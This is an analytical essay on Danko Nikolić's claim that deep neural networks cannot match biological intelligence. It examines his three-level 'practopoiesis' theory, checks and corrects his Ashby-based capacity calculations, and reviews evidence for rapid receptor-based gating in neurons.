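# Danko Nikolić's argument that deep neural networks cannot match biological intelligence

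## How Nikolić counts levels of adaptation

Danko Nikolić is a neuroscientist who joined the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research in Frankfurt in 1999 and spent many years there recording neural activity in the visual cortex. According to *On AI, Brain, and Mind Research*, an undated interview with him, he has since founded two companies, Robots Go Mental and Gating AI, to develop AI that goes beyond deep learning. He therefore has both a scientific and a commercial stake in the theory.

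Nikolić argues that brains adapt at three levels, while the usual artificial neural networks adapt at only two. A learning procedure shapes the artificial network during training, and the finished network then responds to its inputs. In a brain, he says, a third level between these two temporarily rewires the network, within about a second, while the animal perceives or thinks. He concludes that no two-level machine of reasonable size can reach human intelligence.

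The general theory first appeared in a preprint, Nikolić's *Practopoiesis* (2014), and the *Journal of Theoretical Biology* published a revised version, Nikolić's *Practopoiesis* (2015). In May 2015 a second preprint, Nikolić's *Only T3-AI can reach human-level intelligence* (2015), applied the theory to AI and put numbers on it. A later journal article, Nikolić's *Why Deep Neural Nets Cannot Ever Match Biological Intelligence* (2017), has nearly the same abstract as the second preprint, but adds two closing sentences saying that deep networks "will not suffice with fixed network architectures" and will need mechanisms that rapidly alter their architectures. The title makes a stronger claim than this conclusion, since the abstract rules out only networks whose wiring stays fixed while they run and leaves room for networks that can rewire themselves.

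### Networks, training and inference

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that represents its strength. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and sends out a signal that depends on the sum. A deep network arranges its units in many layers. For instance, a photograph enters the first layer as pixel values, and the last layer outputs a label.

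The weights start out random, so the network's labels are worthless at first. During training, a program feeds the network an example, compares the output with the right answer, and works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. The program repeats this procedure, called backpropagation, over many examples. Engineers usually stop training when they are satisfied with the results. After that, the weights stay fixed while the network processes new inputs, which is called inference.

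Brains have rough counterparts to both processes. Plasticity, the slow strengthening, weakening, growth and loss of synapses (the contacts between neurons), corresponds to training. Neural activity, the electrical signalling through those contacts at any moment, corresponds to inference. According to Nikolić, mainstream brain theorists try to explain the mind with plasticity and neural activity alone.

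### From thermostat to species

Nikolić calls his theory practopoiesis, from the Greek for the creation of actions. It belongs to cybernetics, the study of systems that control something through feedback, and it describes any adaptive system as a hierarchy in which each level of mechanisms builds and adjusts the level above. The levels are ranked by what builds what, not by intelligence or authority. Genes are at the bottom and behaviour is at the top, because genes help to make the nervous system, which produces behaviour.

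Nikolić counts levels of adaptation in traverses. He defines a traverse as a process in which a system, as it operates, uses more general knowledge to extract more specific knowledge. Knowledge in this sense requires no awareness, only that a mechanism's settings suit its surroundings so that it acts when and how it should.

His simplest case is a thermostat. Suppose its rule is

output = (target − input) / 3.

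The rule is general because it covers every temperature the room might have. If the room is at 35 degrees and the target is 20, the rule gives −5, which is a specific instruction for this moment. Getting from the rule to the instruction through contact with the room is one traverse, so the thermostat is a T1 system. A book is T0 because, although it may hold far more information than a thermostat, it does nothing with that information by itself. A spinal reflex is T1, and so is a neural network, however large, that engineers have connected to the world and stopped training.

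Adding a learning rule raises the count to two. The rule for changing weights becomes the most general knowledge in the system. Applying it to experience produces a particular set of weights, and applying those weights to a particular input produces a particular response. These steps are the two traverses that make the system T2. Unlike a thermostat, which controls only the room, a T2 system also controls itself. Nikolić imagines one that starts with a thermometer, a heating pad, a few other parts and suitable learning rules, and eventually invents the thermostat.

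Nikolić classes an animal with a brain as T3, with the extra traverse in the middle. Slow learning, driven ultimately by the genes, builds a lasting store of concepts and general knowledge, which he calls the ideatheca. A fast process then uses this store to adjust the network to the current situation, and the adjusted network generates behaviour. A T3 system can thus change itself in two places, the store and the network. A whole species has a fourth traverse at the bottom, because evolution by natural selection changes the genes themselves. Nikolić sees no good evidence of a fifth in nature.

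Nikolić's idea of intelligence includes both traverses and variety, the number of different states a system can take or tell apart. The two are largely independent. A human brain and a mouse brain have the same number of traverses, but the human brain does more because it has more variety. A bacterium with a genome of 1.3 megabytes counts as more adaptive than a computer holding gigabytes because it has more traverses, even though the computer is better at tasks such as accounting. A higher T-number means that a system can revise more of itself, which does not by itself make it better at any task.

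### The hierarchy as policies

For readers from machine learning, Nikolić restates the scheme in terms of policies. A policy is a set of rules saying what to do in which situation, and the Greek letter π stands for it. Ordinarily a policy acts on the world. Nikolić allows a policy to act on another policy as well, and writes an animal as

π_G → π_A → π_N → U.

Here π_G is the policy stored in the genes, which includes the mechanisms of slow learning. It shapes π_A, the rules of fast adaptation, which adjust π_N, the properties of the neural network. The network acts on U, the surrounding world (*Umwelt* in German). Each arrow is a traverse, so an individual animal has three. Adding evolution, π_E, at the start of the chain gives four for a species.

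Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, comes out one arrow short. Consider a program learning to play a game. One policy, π_x, takes the state of the board and picks a move. A learning algorithm such as Q-learning, which keeps estimates of how much reward each move will lead to, revises π_x in the light of the score. Nikolić treats that algorithm as a policy too, π_y, whose actions happen to fall on π_x instead of on the board:

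π_y → π_x → U.

The agent is T2 because there are two arrows. Its two policies take different inputs: π_x takes the state of the game and π_y takes the reward. Switching learning off removes the first arrow and leaves a well-trained T1 agent. The preprint applies the same reasoning to animals. In this scheme, a person who could no longer form any new long-term memories would have dropped from T3 to T2.

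Nikolić's scheme counts genes as a level of the individual because gene expression continues throughout life, responding to conditions and rebuilding tissue. An engineer who writes a program's learning algorithm and leaves is in the position of evolution, outside the individual and prior to it. This is a fair answer to the possible objection that the animal gets credit for its genes while the program gets none for its engineers. If an engineer keeps retuning the system, the extra adaptation belongs to the engineer and the machine together.

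### What qualifies as a separate level

Almost any complicated machine has parts that influence other parts, so the count would mean little without a test. Nikolić gives three conditions for a level. Its mechanisms must detect a need to act and then act. They must create or adjust the level above, which can then run for a while on its own. They must also receive feedback from the environment that suits their own job. In the knee-jerk reflex, for example, the neurons respond to one kind of signal, and the gene-expression mechanisms that built the reflex respond to another. A lower mechanism that gets signals only from inside the system cannot adapt the system to anything outside, so it does not count as a level.

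The layers of a deep network do not count as separate levels, and neither do the successive stages of vision in the brain. They form a hierarchy of processing, in which each stage passes its results to the next, but the units in an early layer do not build the units in a later one, and one learning rule adjusts them all. A network with a hundred layers therefore has the same T-number as a network with two. Neurons that influence each other in both directions also share a level, because neither is more general than the other. The steps of a process that runs to its end once it has started, as when a cell reads a gene and assembles the protein, share a level too.

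The test excludes some kinds of learning. Hebbian learning strengthens or weakens a synapse according to the activity of the two neurons it joins, often depending on which fired first. Nikolić doubts that this timing carries much information about the outside world, and he points out that the rule cannot replace itself when it doesn't suit the circumstances. He concludes that adding such a non-adaptive learning mechanism to a T1 network gives it more variety but leaves it a T1 network. Metaplasticity, in which the rules of plasticity change, might qualify as a further level below plasticity, but he leaves the question open because nobody knows whether each of its layers gets its own feedback.

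Applying the test still takes a good deal of judgement. The analyst decides what the system is, and a cell, an animal and a species each give a different count. Nikolić also sets aside levels that carry little variety because they contribute little to the whole, so someone has to decide how little is too little. A level does not need its own sense organ either. In the second preprint, a single camera can inform both the network and the rules that adjust it. One therefore cannot read a system's T-number off its wiring diagram, although the count is not arbitrary. Two careful people could disagree about whether a particular mechanism adds a traverse or only makes an existing one richer, and the thesis about deep networks depends on such decisions.

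### Anapoiesis

Nikolić calls the middle traverse anapoiesis, roughly "making again". In his account, the brain keeps a general version of its settings in the long-term store and remakes the detailed settings for a situation when they are needed, rather than keeping those for every situation active all the time.

Nine random letters are hard to remember after a glance, but IBMFBIKGB is easy for anyone who recognises a computer company and two security agencies, because only three items remain. The psychologist George Miller described this effect in 1956 and called it chunking. Nikolić interprets it as anapoiesis. The first letters hint at something the reader learned long ago, and the brain rebuilds it in working memory, the small store that holds what a person is thinking about now. Further letters confirm the guess or count against it, and if it is wrong the brain tries another. The problem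 reaches the slow learning mechanisms only when repeated guesses fail, and those mechanisms may then add to what the reader knows.

Nikolić uses a clinical test to separate the quick process from the slow one. In the Wisconsin card-sorting test, a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number and hears only "correct" or "wrong". The rule changes without warning. Everyone already knows how to match red with red, so the person only has to switch between familiar rules, and Nikolić grants that two traverses are enough for that. If the rules are strange, so that a green reference card goes with a red one or three items go with a square, the person must first learn them through much trial and error and can switch between them quickly only afterwards. Both learning the rules and switching between them takes three traverses. Researchers had already built neural networks that matched human performance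 on the ordinary test, but they had either written the rules in by hand or trained them in beforehand, so Nikolić credits the programmers with supplying the missing level. This is a large concession, because it means that quick switching alone does not distinguish a T3 system from a T2 system. A T3 system must also be able to build up its own stock of things to switch between.

Nikolić argues that plasticity and neural activity are not enough for all this, partly because of forgetting. A hedgehog leaves its shelter, crosses open ground, enters a wood and finds food, and what it should expect changes every few steps. A T2 system, he argues, can efficiently learn only one set of rules at a time, so adjusting to the wood would mean overwriting what it had learned about open ground. Artificial networks do have this problem, which researchers call catastrophic interference. But a footnote in the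 same paper mentions the usual remedy, which is to mix examples of both situations during training, and a network trained that way holds both sets of responses at once. Nikolić replies, correctly, that real life does not present situations in such a mix. His argument is therefore about learning things one after another, and it does not show that a network that has finished learning must fail when the scene changes.

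The other part of the answer concerns speed, and it goes deeper. Learning is normally slower than thinking. Take the learning traverse away from a T2 system and a single traverse is left, neural activity, which has to do the thinking and produce the behaviour as well. A T3 system has two left. One adjusts the network and the other runs it, and the results of running it guide the next adjustment. Hence Nikolić's slogan that "a thought is an adaptation". The summary on his website, Nikolić's *Practopoiesis*, puts the contrast in terms of equations. Let x be the activity of a network, w its connection strengths and s the input from the senses, so that the activity changes according to

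dx/dt = f(x, s; w).

Nikolić holds that thinking mainly changes w, while x is used to carry signals and test the result. This differs from the conventional view, in which a thought is a path that x follows while w stays fixed.

The psychology he cites fits both this picture and the conventional one. People reconstruct memories instead of replaying them, and a driver who gets to work on habit has to concentrate in an unfamiliar city. Chunking shows that working memory draws on long-term knowledge, but an experiment with letters cannot reveal whether the brain briefly altered its connections or only its activity. A network with fixed w can still treat the same input differently at different times if it feeds some of its activity back into itself, because x then carries a trace of what came before. We cannot tell from the definitions alone whether such a trace could serve the same function as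 anapoiesis. To settle that, Nikolić needs a reason to think that fixed connections have too little capacity, and he offers a calculation.

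## The calculation that a fixed network is too small for real life

Nikolić compares the number of states that a brain with fixed connections can take with the number of situations that a person has to tell apart, and he finds far more situations than states. The figures come from his May 2015 preprint, and the abstract of his 2017 article still relies on this calculation. *AI-Kindergarten*, his web page about a method for raising AI systems instead of programming them, lists both papers without correcting either.

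### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The comparison starts from a theorem that the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby presents as a game in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Player D, for disturbance, picks a row in a table of letters. Player R, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column. The outcome is the letter where the two cross, and R tries to get the same letter every time.

Suppose the table has nine rows and three columns, and no letter occurs twice in any column. R can then get the same letter from at most three rows, because each further row requires a column that R has not yet used for that letter. Over all nine rows, at least 9/3 = 3 different letters must turn up. Ashby usually measures variety in bits, where n bits correspond to 2^n possibilities, and the division then becomes a subtraction:

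V_O ≥ V_D − V_R.

Here V_O is the variety of outcomes, V_D the variety of disturbances and V_R the variety of the regulator's moves. This relation is called the law of requisite variety. To keep the outcome constant, the regulator needs at least as many moves as there are disturbances. For example, a press photographer whose twenty subjects all differ in distance and exposure needs a camera with at least twenty settings. The law is a mathematical fact about tables that match disturbances and moves to outcomes, so no invention can get around it.

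The law assumes, however, that no letter occurs twice in a column, which means that the same response never works for two different disturbances. When one response suits many disturbances, R can manage with fewer moves. Nikolić leaves this condition out and says that a controller must have at least as many states as the thing it controls. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in an online reference work, warns that this popular version does not hold in general. Its example is a bacterium that can only raise or lower the rate of its random movements, yet finds food and avoids many kinds of poison.

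Nikolić links moves to memory using Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem that a successful regulator must be a model of whatever it regulates. A system can produce any amount of variety by generating noise, but only responses informed by knowledge of the world help it survive. Nikolić infers that the size of a system's memory limits how many situations it can handle.

### From synapses to scenes

Nikolić assumes the brain has 100 billion neurons with about 1,000 synapses each, or 10^14 synapses. He uses an optimistic estimate by the neuroscientist Thomas Bartol and colleagues that one synapse can store 4.6 bits, enough for about 24 distinguishable strengths. The total is 4.6 × 10^14 bits, which he converts to about 2.4 × 10^15 states and rounds to 10^15. He treats this as the largest number of different responses an adult brain could make without further learning.

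Nikolić illustrates a brain without further learning with the patient H.M., who could form no new long-term memories after surgeons removed the inner part of the temporal lobe on both sides. H.M. kept what he already knew, and he could still hold a conversation, read and watch a film. If a normal brain has only two levels, H.M. was left with one, and the ceiling of 10^15 applied to all the sentences and events he could respond to for the rest of his life. The example rules out the reply that people cope with new sentences by storing them in long-term memory. H.M. could still learn some motor skills, but that hardly affects the point about sentences.

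On the other side of the comparison is the variety of real life. Nikolić credits an educated English speaker with 15,000 words, including 8,250 nouns, 3,000 verbs and 3,000 adjectives. The number of noun-verb-noun sentences is

8,250 × 3,000 × 8,250 ≈ 2 × 10^11,

which is well below the ceiling. An adjective in front of each noun multiplies this by nine million and gives about 2 × 10^18 five-word sentences, hundreds of times more than the ceiling allows. Most of them mean nothing, as Nikolić concedes, quoting a randomly generated example: "Our insult prices the flame." But people can hear that two nonsense sentences differ. A brain with only 10^15 states, he argues, should be unable to notice the difference between most pairs.

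Vision gives larger numbers. Experiments suggest that people can hold about four familiar objects in visual working memory. With 10,000 categories of object, there are (10^4)^4 = 10^16 combinations, which is over the limit. Nikolić allows that the true capacity may be three objects, which would give 10^12 combinations, a number the brain can cope with. His case therefore depends on how much each object's appearance can vary. The same car can appear in many sizes, orientations, colours and patterns of shading. If each object comes in 10,000 forms, he calculates 10^48 possible scenes of three objects and 10^64 of four. Revising the estimated number of synapses could not close a gap that large.

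### How many states the synapses have

The main error is in converting bits to states. Combining distinctions multiplies the numbers of possibilities but adds the bits, which are logarithms of those numbers. In one of Ashby's exercises, a farmer can distinguish eight breeds of chick but not their sex, while his wife can tell their sex but not their breed. Together they can distinguish 8 × 2 = 16 kinds, which in bits is 3 + 1 = 4.

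Nikolić's total of 4.6 × 10^14 bits follows this rule, but his 2.4 × 10^15 states do not. He gets that number by multiplying 24 strengths by 10^14 synapses, which amounts to adding up the states of all the synapses. By the same method, the farmer and his wife could distinguish only 8 + 2 = 10 kinds of chick. If the synapses vary independently, 24 has to be multiplied by itself 10^14 times, and the number of states is

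2^(4.6 × 10^14),

which has about 138 trillion digits. Fifty on-off switches are enough for 10^15 settings. Real synapses do not vary with complete independence, and most of their possible settings would make a useless brain, but they would have to be tied together to an absurd degree to leave the whole brain with no more freedom than fifty switches.

Even the corrected number counts the different brains that learning could have produced, which is not what Nikolić wants to measure. When learning is frozen, a brain's synapses stay in one setting and only its activity changes from moment to moment. If we count each of its 10^11 neurons as either firing or silent, there are 2^(10^11) possible patterns of activity. Nikolić can object that few of these patterns carry knowledge about the world, but then he needs another way to count the ones that do.

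### One template for each situation

The calculation can be read more charitably. Nikolić also asks how many templates the brain can store, and he supposes that it recognises an input by comparing it with all of them at once. If every situation needs its own template, and every template takes up some memory, then the number of templates cannot be much larger than the number of bits. On this reading, 10^15 is a generous estimate for the brain. Picking out one sentence from 2 × 10^18 takes about 61 bits, so the synapses could hold only about 7.5 trillion such templates. That is enough for every three-word sentence but far too few for every five-word one, as Nikolić says.

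The conclusion depends on the assumption that a brain needs a template for each situation, which Nikolić's example of five-word sentences can test. He claims that a simulated network of 100 billion neurons would be too small to give each five-word sentence a different response. If a pattern of activity counts as a response, seventy on-off units are enough. Fourteen units can give each of 15,000 words its own code, because 2^14 = 16,384, so five groups of fourteen can give every possible five-word sentence its own pattern. A fixed circuit can then tell whether two sentences differ by comparing just seventy pairs of units.

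A fixed circuit can also compute correct answers, which matters if someone objects that labelling a sentence is not the same as doing something sensible with it. An adder, the circuit in a computer chip that adds two numbers, does this without learning or changing its wiring. One for 64-bit numbers needs a few hundred logic gates. Each stage takes one binary digit from each number and a carry from the stage before, and outputs a digit of the sum and a new carry. The circuit handles 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) pairs of numbers and produces more than 10^19 different sums without storing any of them.

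Nikolić maintains that no new algorithm or architecture could overcome the limits of a two-level system, because he already assumes that the system codes everything as efficiently as possible. But he assumes only that it packs its templates as tightly as possible, so his figures don't apply to the adder, which has no templates.

Ashby had made much the same point in the book that sets out the law. He describes a water bath, controlled by a thermostat, that faces one of three disturbances at a time: a cold draught, sunshine, or a cold object dropped into the water. Over 400 disturbances there are 3^400 possible sequences, or about 10^191, far more than the count for any of Nikolić's scenes. Full regulation requires an equal variety of response sequences. A machine with three rules, one for each disturbance, satisfies the law by generating that variety as the disturbances occur. Ashby also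 warns that regularities among the disturbances may make their variety smaller than first estimated, so a task that seems impossible can turn out to be achievable.

Nikolić accepts part of this in his general theory. In *Practopoiesis* he writes that a few general rules can yield many specific ones, and he gives artificial neural networks as an example. The thermostat in his own example needs no template for 35 degrees. He thinks a single level fails in real life because there are too many possible combinations of events to store, but a system that works by rules does not have to store them.

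Nikolić's strongest reply would be that addition follows a simple rule and daily life does not, but the way he reaches his large numbers weakens it. He multiplies nouns by verbs by adjectives, and categories by appearances, as though each varied independently. A system can largely handle such parts separately. Suppose it stores a template for each of 10,000 categories of object in each of 10,000 forms. That makes 10^8 templates, which fit within 10^15 ten million times over, and the system can apply them to the objects in a scene one at a time. Often it does not need to respond differently to each form, since a cup in a different light is usually still something to drink from, and Ashby's condition about repeated outcomes matters here.

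The parts do affect each other. "Dog bites man" means something different from "man bites dog", and objects in a scene can partly hide one another. A system therefore needs rules for relations as well as for parts. These rules may be very hard to learn, but the system still does not need a separate record for every sentence or scene.

People also sometimes examine things part by part. Nikolić prints two random strings of fourteen letters that differ in one place, and observes that a reader can find the difference only by a slow search. He takes this as a limit on what people can see at a glance. The example also shows that people can tell apart two things for which they have no template.

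### The gain from a third level

Nikolić's remedy is anapoiesis, the quick middle traverse. He assigns 10^12 states to the ideatheca, the long-term store, and 10^10 to the adjustable part of the network. Multiplying them gives 10^22. He thinks one adjustable bit per neuron would be enough, such as a mechanism that switches each neuron on or off. Because he assumes that variety grows in proportion to size, he calculates that a brain without this extra level would need ten million times as much tissue to match one that has it. He later makes a related argument from scaling laws, which describe how networks improve as they grow.

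The third level gives an advantage because Nikolić adds the states of the parts within a level but multiplies the states of different levels. If he used either operation throughout, the fixed network would have more states than the three-level brain. With multiplication, we could divide the fixed network into two halves with 5 × 10^14 states each, and the product would be 2.5 × 10^29, more than ten million times the figure for the three-level brain. With addition, the three-level brain would have 10^12 + 10^10 states, about a thousandth of the number he gives the fixed network.

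Multiplying the two levels is questionable. Ashby points out that the variety of a combination equals the full product only if the parts vary independently, but in Nikolić's theory the ideatheca controls the settings of the network. Nikolić illustrates the multiplication with a memory that holds a million characters and a loader that can fill it with only ten different books. He multiplies ten by a million to get ten million states, but a memory that can only ever contain one of ten books has ten states.

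10^22 is also too small for the task Nikolić set. He calls it "much more suitable" than 10^15 and says there is room to increase it, but scenes of three objects supposedly require 10^48. By that standard, a brain with three levels falls short by a factor of 10^26, and H.M., who Nikolić says had 10^22 combinations after the surgery, should have been unable to make sense of an ordinary room.

### Smaller errors

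Several other figures in the preprint are wrong.

| Quantity | Nikolić's figure | Recalculated from his assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes of three objects | 10^48 | 10^24 |
| Scenes of four objects | 10^64 | 10^32 |
| Possible texts in a million-character store | 10^156 | 26^1,000,000, or about 10^1,414,973 |
| 4.6 × 10^14 bits in terabytes | roughly 500 | about 58 |
| Rapidly changing share of memory (10^10 out of 10^15) | 1/1,000 | 1/100,000 |
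| 1.5 × 10^7 kg of brain tissue | more than all living people's brains | ten million brains |

Only the figures for scenes affect the argument. With 10^4 categories and 10^4 forms, one object has 10^8 possibilities, so three objects have (10^8)^3 = 10^24 and four have (10^8)^4 = 10^32. Nikolić instead raised the number of category combinations, 10^12, to the fourth power. The corrected numbers still exceed 10^15, so on the template reading a fixed network still fails. They also exceed 10^22, so the three-level brain fails as well, by a factor of a hundred for three objects and ten billion for four.

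The figure of 10^156 is a million to the power of 26, but it should be 26 to the power of a million. The correct number is far larger and would have better supported Nikolić's point that a small store can do a lot if it can replace its contents. The error about brain tissue makes a two-level brain seem even less feasible than his calculation implies. Ten million brains are a little over a thousandth of the world's total, though an animal that needed that much tissue would still be impossible.

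### Where storage does run out

Nikolić is right that storing cases one by one does not scale. If every five-word sentence called for a yes or a no, and the answers were all unrelated, a system would need 2 × 10^18 bits to get them all right, about 4,000 times his estimate of the brain's capacity. Compression could not reduce this number, because the answers would have no pattern. Any system that copes with real life at a reasonable size must therefore reuse what it knows about the parts of a situation when those parts appear in a new combination.

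Rapid rewiring would not help the brain in a world without patterns, though. A three-level brain's quick adjustments depend on what it has already stored and on what it senses, so the same number of bits limits how many unrelated answers it can give. Where the world does have patterns, a fixed network can use them too. Nikolić can still argue that rewiring lets a brain reuse knowledge with fewer parts or less training, or simply that brains reuse knowledge this way. To support either claim, he needs evidence about what neurons do in the second or so that a thought takes.

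## Rapid rewiring in the brain and in Nikolić's AI designs

Nikolić first looked for anapoiesis in fast adaptation, in which a neuron changes its response while the stimulus stays the same. His blog post *Finding an Alternative to Connectionism*, which builds on his 2015 paper, shows a retinal neuron that fired strongly for the first 200 to 300 milliseconds of a half-second stimulus and then almost stopped, in all 15 repetitions. In the visual cortex, activity at one recording site fell to less than a third after about 100 milliseconds, while another site stayed fairly active. He argues that this timing fits because a thought also takes at least 100 milliseconds. But many other processes in the brain take about as long, so the match is weak evidence.

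The term "adaptation" describes what neurons do without explaining how they do it. Nikolić writes in *Where is the mind within the brain?* (2022) that nobody had identified a mechanism when he coined the word "anapoiesis". He now thinks fast adaptation is probably an effect of molecules called metabotropic receptors and the ion channels they control. He also declares that he is working on a patent for an AI technology based on the same idea.

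### From a chemical signal to a closed branch

A neuron receives signals on branching fibres called dendrites. The signals depend on ion channels, pores in the cell membrane that let electrically charged particles through. At a fast synapse the receptor is itself a channel, which opens when a neurotransmitter binds to it and soon closes again. A metabotropic receptor has no pore and works through intermediaries:

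1. A ligand, a molecule that fits the receptor, arrives from outside the cell. It is often a neurotransmitter that has leaked from a nearby synapse.
2. The receptor releases a G protein inside the cell.
3. The G protein activates an ion channel, either by binding to it or through further chemical reactions.
4. The channel changes how well that stretch of membrane conducts signals.

If many potassium channels open along a dendrite, for example, current leaks out and a signal from the far end of the branch fades before it reaches the cell body, so the branch is effectively disconnected.

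Nikolić proposes that most of the brain's branches are closed at any moment and that activity flows through a small subnetwork suited to the task. In his view, selecting that subnetwork is the mental operation itself. Perceiving a grandmother, for example, means opening the network for dealing with grandmothers. Seeing a nightgown and then a small nose leads quickly to that network. If the nose is large, a longer search begins and ends with the wolf.

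The switches must be local, sturdy and transient. They must be local so that the circuit being rewired makes the decision itself, since a second network to direct it would take up too much tissue. They must be sturdy enough to keep their settings while new input arrives, but transient so that the brain can return to earlier tasks. Nikolić uses sensory memory, which holds an image for 200 to 300 milliseconds and a sound for up to 10 seconds, to estimate how long a setting should last. He says that changes in a neuron's voltage last only several milliseconds, while the channels hold a new state for several hundred milliseconds to minutes, and that electrical input cannot reset the channels.

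He accepts that this arrangement works only if life is divided into situations, such as driving or eating lunch, in which most knowledge is irrelevant. If demands arrived at random, a conventional network with all its knowledge available at once would do better.

A channel's state shows only in how the circuit treats its next input, so one brain area cannot pass that state to another as a signal. Nikolić therefore rejects the usual picture of vision as a pipeline and describes thinking as repeated rounds of input, each adjusting how the brain handles the next. These adjustments must be fast, and his evidence that the chemistry is fast enough comes from the eye, where a longer chain of reactions turns light into an electrical signal in tens of milliseconds at most. The study he cites for that figure concerns rhabdomeric photoreceptors, the kind found in insects, which use a different chain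 of reactions from the human one he describes.

Nikolić thinks the fastest perception, at about 100 milliseconds, leaves time for one or two rounds of rewiring. But people can recognise an animal in a photograph shown for only 20 milliseconds, which has gone by the second round. Ordinary neural activity could hold the picture after the flash while the gates change, but Nikolić says it cannot do this for long.

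### The case against inhibition

Inhibition is the more familiar way to block a path. Some neurons release the neurotransmitter GABA, which makes their targets less likely to fire. Nikolić objects that the effect wears off in about 20 milliseconds, so keeping a path closed for 200 milliseconds would take about ten inputs in a row, which another network would have to supply. He adds that inhibitory neurons make up only 10 to 25 percent of neurons in the cerebral cortex, or roughly one for every 10,000 synapses. Many are also electrically coupled and activate each other, which makes their control even less precise.

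These objections apply to fast inhibition, but the paper's clearest example of a gate is slow inhibition. When researchers stimulated an inhibitory neuron in the hippocampus of a normal mouse, the receiving cell showed a brief inhibitory current and then a long one. In mice without the gene for GIRK2, one of the G protein-gated channels, only the brief current remained. The experiment shows that such a channel can prolong the effect of a short signal. But an inhibitory neuron set the gate here, so the shortage of inhibitory neurons limits this kind of gate too.

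Nikolić can reply that the brain has many other ligands and at least 50 types of metabotropic receptor to detect them. Two neighbouring branches could respond differently to the same leaked molecule if they carried different receptors. He gives no measurement of how finely the brain can select paths in this way. *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks* (2020) names shunting inhibition, which makes a membrane leaky and so weakens its other inputs, as one way that real neurons gate signals.

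### What the experiments support

Physiologists agree that these receptors and channels exist throughout the nervous system and change how neurons respond. In 2020, Mototaka Suzuki and Matthew Larkum found that both anaesthetics and drugs that block metabotropic receptors made it much harder for input to a dendrite to produce output from the cell. With Jaan Aru, they proposed that the receptors keep the path through the dendrite open during consciousness. That role is more modest than the one Nikolić proposes, in which gates switch continually as a person thinks. A 2022 study of the roundworm *C. elegans* found something closer to switching. Metabotropic receptors altered neural pathways as the worm used chemical signals to choose between courses of development.

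Nikolić also reinterprets his own recordings from the visual cortex. Neurons there carried information about a flashed image for at least 500 milliseconds after it disappeared. When he and his colleagues flashed three images in a row, the response to each also contained information about the one before. They first thought activity was circulating in the network, but he now suspects that gates had changed its path. He says he knows of no conventional model that accumulates information like this. Yet the recordings also fit a 2002 model by Wolfgang Maass and colleagues, which his paper cites. In that model, a recurrent network, which feeds its activity back into itself, retains traces of recent inputs.

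The paper acknowledges that no study had been designed to test whether these molecules select subnetworks. No one knows the rules by which receptors would learn when to open and close a path, which is a serious gap because a brain whose gates could not learn would not count as T3.

Nikolić nevertheless claims that the gates carry out all of cognition. He argues that if ordinary activity carried out half of it, half of the scaling problem (the steep growth in resources that deep networks need as they improve) would remain. This argument infers what the brain would have to do if conventional networks scale as badly as he says. The physiology supports a much weaker claim, that slow changes in the membrane help determine which signals get through.

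### Tests that Nikolić proposed

Nikolić suggests blocking the receptors with drugs, removing the channels genetically, and then repeating the experiment with a sequence of images. He predicts that responses will carry less information about earlier images. If they clearly do not, that would be evidence against his view. If they do, the result would show that the molecules help the cortex retain information, but not that their states are the thoughts, since a network whose thoughts consisted of its activity could also depend on slow currents.

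An earlier proposal, in the November 2019 Sapien Labs blog post *A First Test of Hierarchical Adaptations*, uses the knee-jerk reflex. Nikolić imagines stimulating one sensory neuron of the reflex at random times and recording from a motor neuron while the person stands, crouches, runs, jumps or carries a 10-kilogram backpack. He predicts that the response to the same stimulus will change within a second when the situation changes, and will generally be stronger when the leg needs more force. If the response stayed fixed, or varied without relation to the load, he would reject the hypothesis for this reflex and regard the result as "a serious blow" to the theory.

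Nikolić deserves credit for saying what would count against him, but his test is too easy to pass. Clinicians already strengthen weak reflexes with the Jendrassik manoeuvre, in which the patient typically hooks the fingers together and pulls. Iowa State University's *Assessment of Patellar and Achilles Reflexes* says this probably works by reducing the inhibition of motor neurons, although in experiments it sometimes has no effect or even weakens the reflex. The motor neurons of a loaded leg also receive more excitation already, which brings them closer to firing, so the same stimulus could produce a larger response without any rewiring. A useful experiment would have to hold that excitation constant and then block the receptors.

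Nikolić describes the knee experiment as hypothetical and refers readers to a 2016 book chapter for more realistic designs. In the later interview *On AI, Brain, and Mind Research*, he complains that the field has been slow to invest in testing the receptor hypothesis.

### What gates add in models

Goto, Lopez Rios and colleagues (2025) studied gating in simulations. Their paper, *Neuromodulation-inspired gated associative memory networks*, starts with a standard model of memory in which a network of *N* neurons stores *P* patterns in its connections. Given a rough version of one pattern, the network settles into the stored version. In their version of the model, recall collapses once *P/N* exceeds about 0.13, or 130 patterns for 1,000 neurons.

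They then gave each neuron a gate that responds to activity elsewhere in the network. If x is a neuron's activity and z the chemical signal reaching it, then

dx/dt = σ(z) × (input from the network − x),

where σ(z) lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the neuron updates normally, and at 0 it freezes. The team loaded 400 patterns into 1,000 neurons and gave the network a fairly good cue. Without gates, its activity moved towards the right pattern, stayed near it for a while and drifted away. With gates that were either fully open or fully closed, some neurons froze while the activity was near the pattern and kept the rest from leaving. The stored connections never changed.

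Below the usual limit, recall was slightly less accurate with the gates than without them. The final state also depended on the quality of the cue, because the gated network could stop at many points near a memory instead of completing it. Gates that opened and closed gradually only delayed the loss.

This result supports Nikolić's general idea that temporary gating can give a network abilities that its fixed connections alone do not provide, but it doesn't favour his mechanism. Random connections control the gates, which freeze whole neurons instead of closing branches. Goto and colleagues also note that shunting inhibition could have an equivalent effect.

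A 2024 study is closer to what Nikolić needs because its gates learn. *Flexible Task Abstractions Emerge in Linear Networks with Fast and Bounded Units* describes a simple network whose connection weights and gates both adjust to reduce error, the gates faster than the weights. The weights formed modules for different tasks, and the gates learned to switch between them. The fast gates protected old knowledge by directing new learning elsewhere, and the more specialised the modules became, the faster the gates could adjust. Nikolić predicts this kind of protection against forgetting. But the network learned by gradient descent, the standard training method, which he considers insufficient for a brain-like system.

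### AI-Kindergarten

Nikolić's oldest proposed solution concerns the bottom of the hierarchy. A child is born with genes that guide its learning, and a machine has nothing equivalent. He told Emerj, an AI research firm, that this inborn knowledge is too complex for people to program. He instead proposes AI-Kindergarten, in which machines would acquire it by interacting with people.

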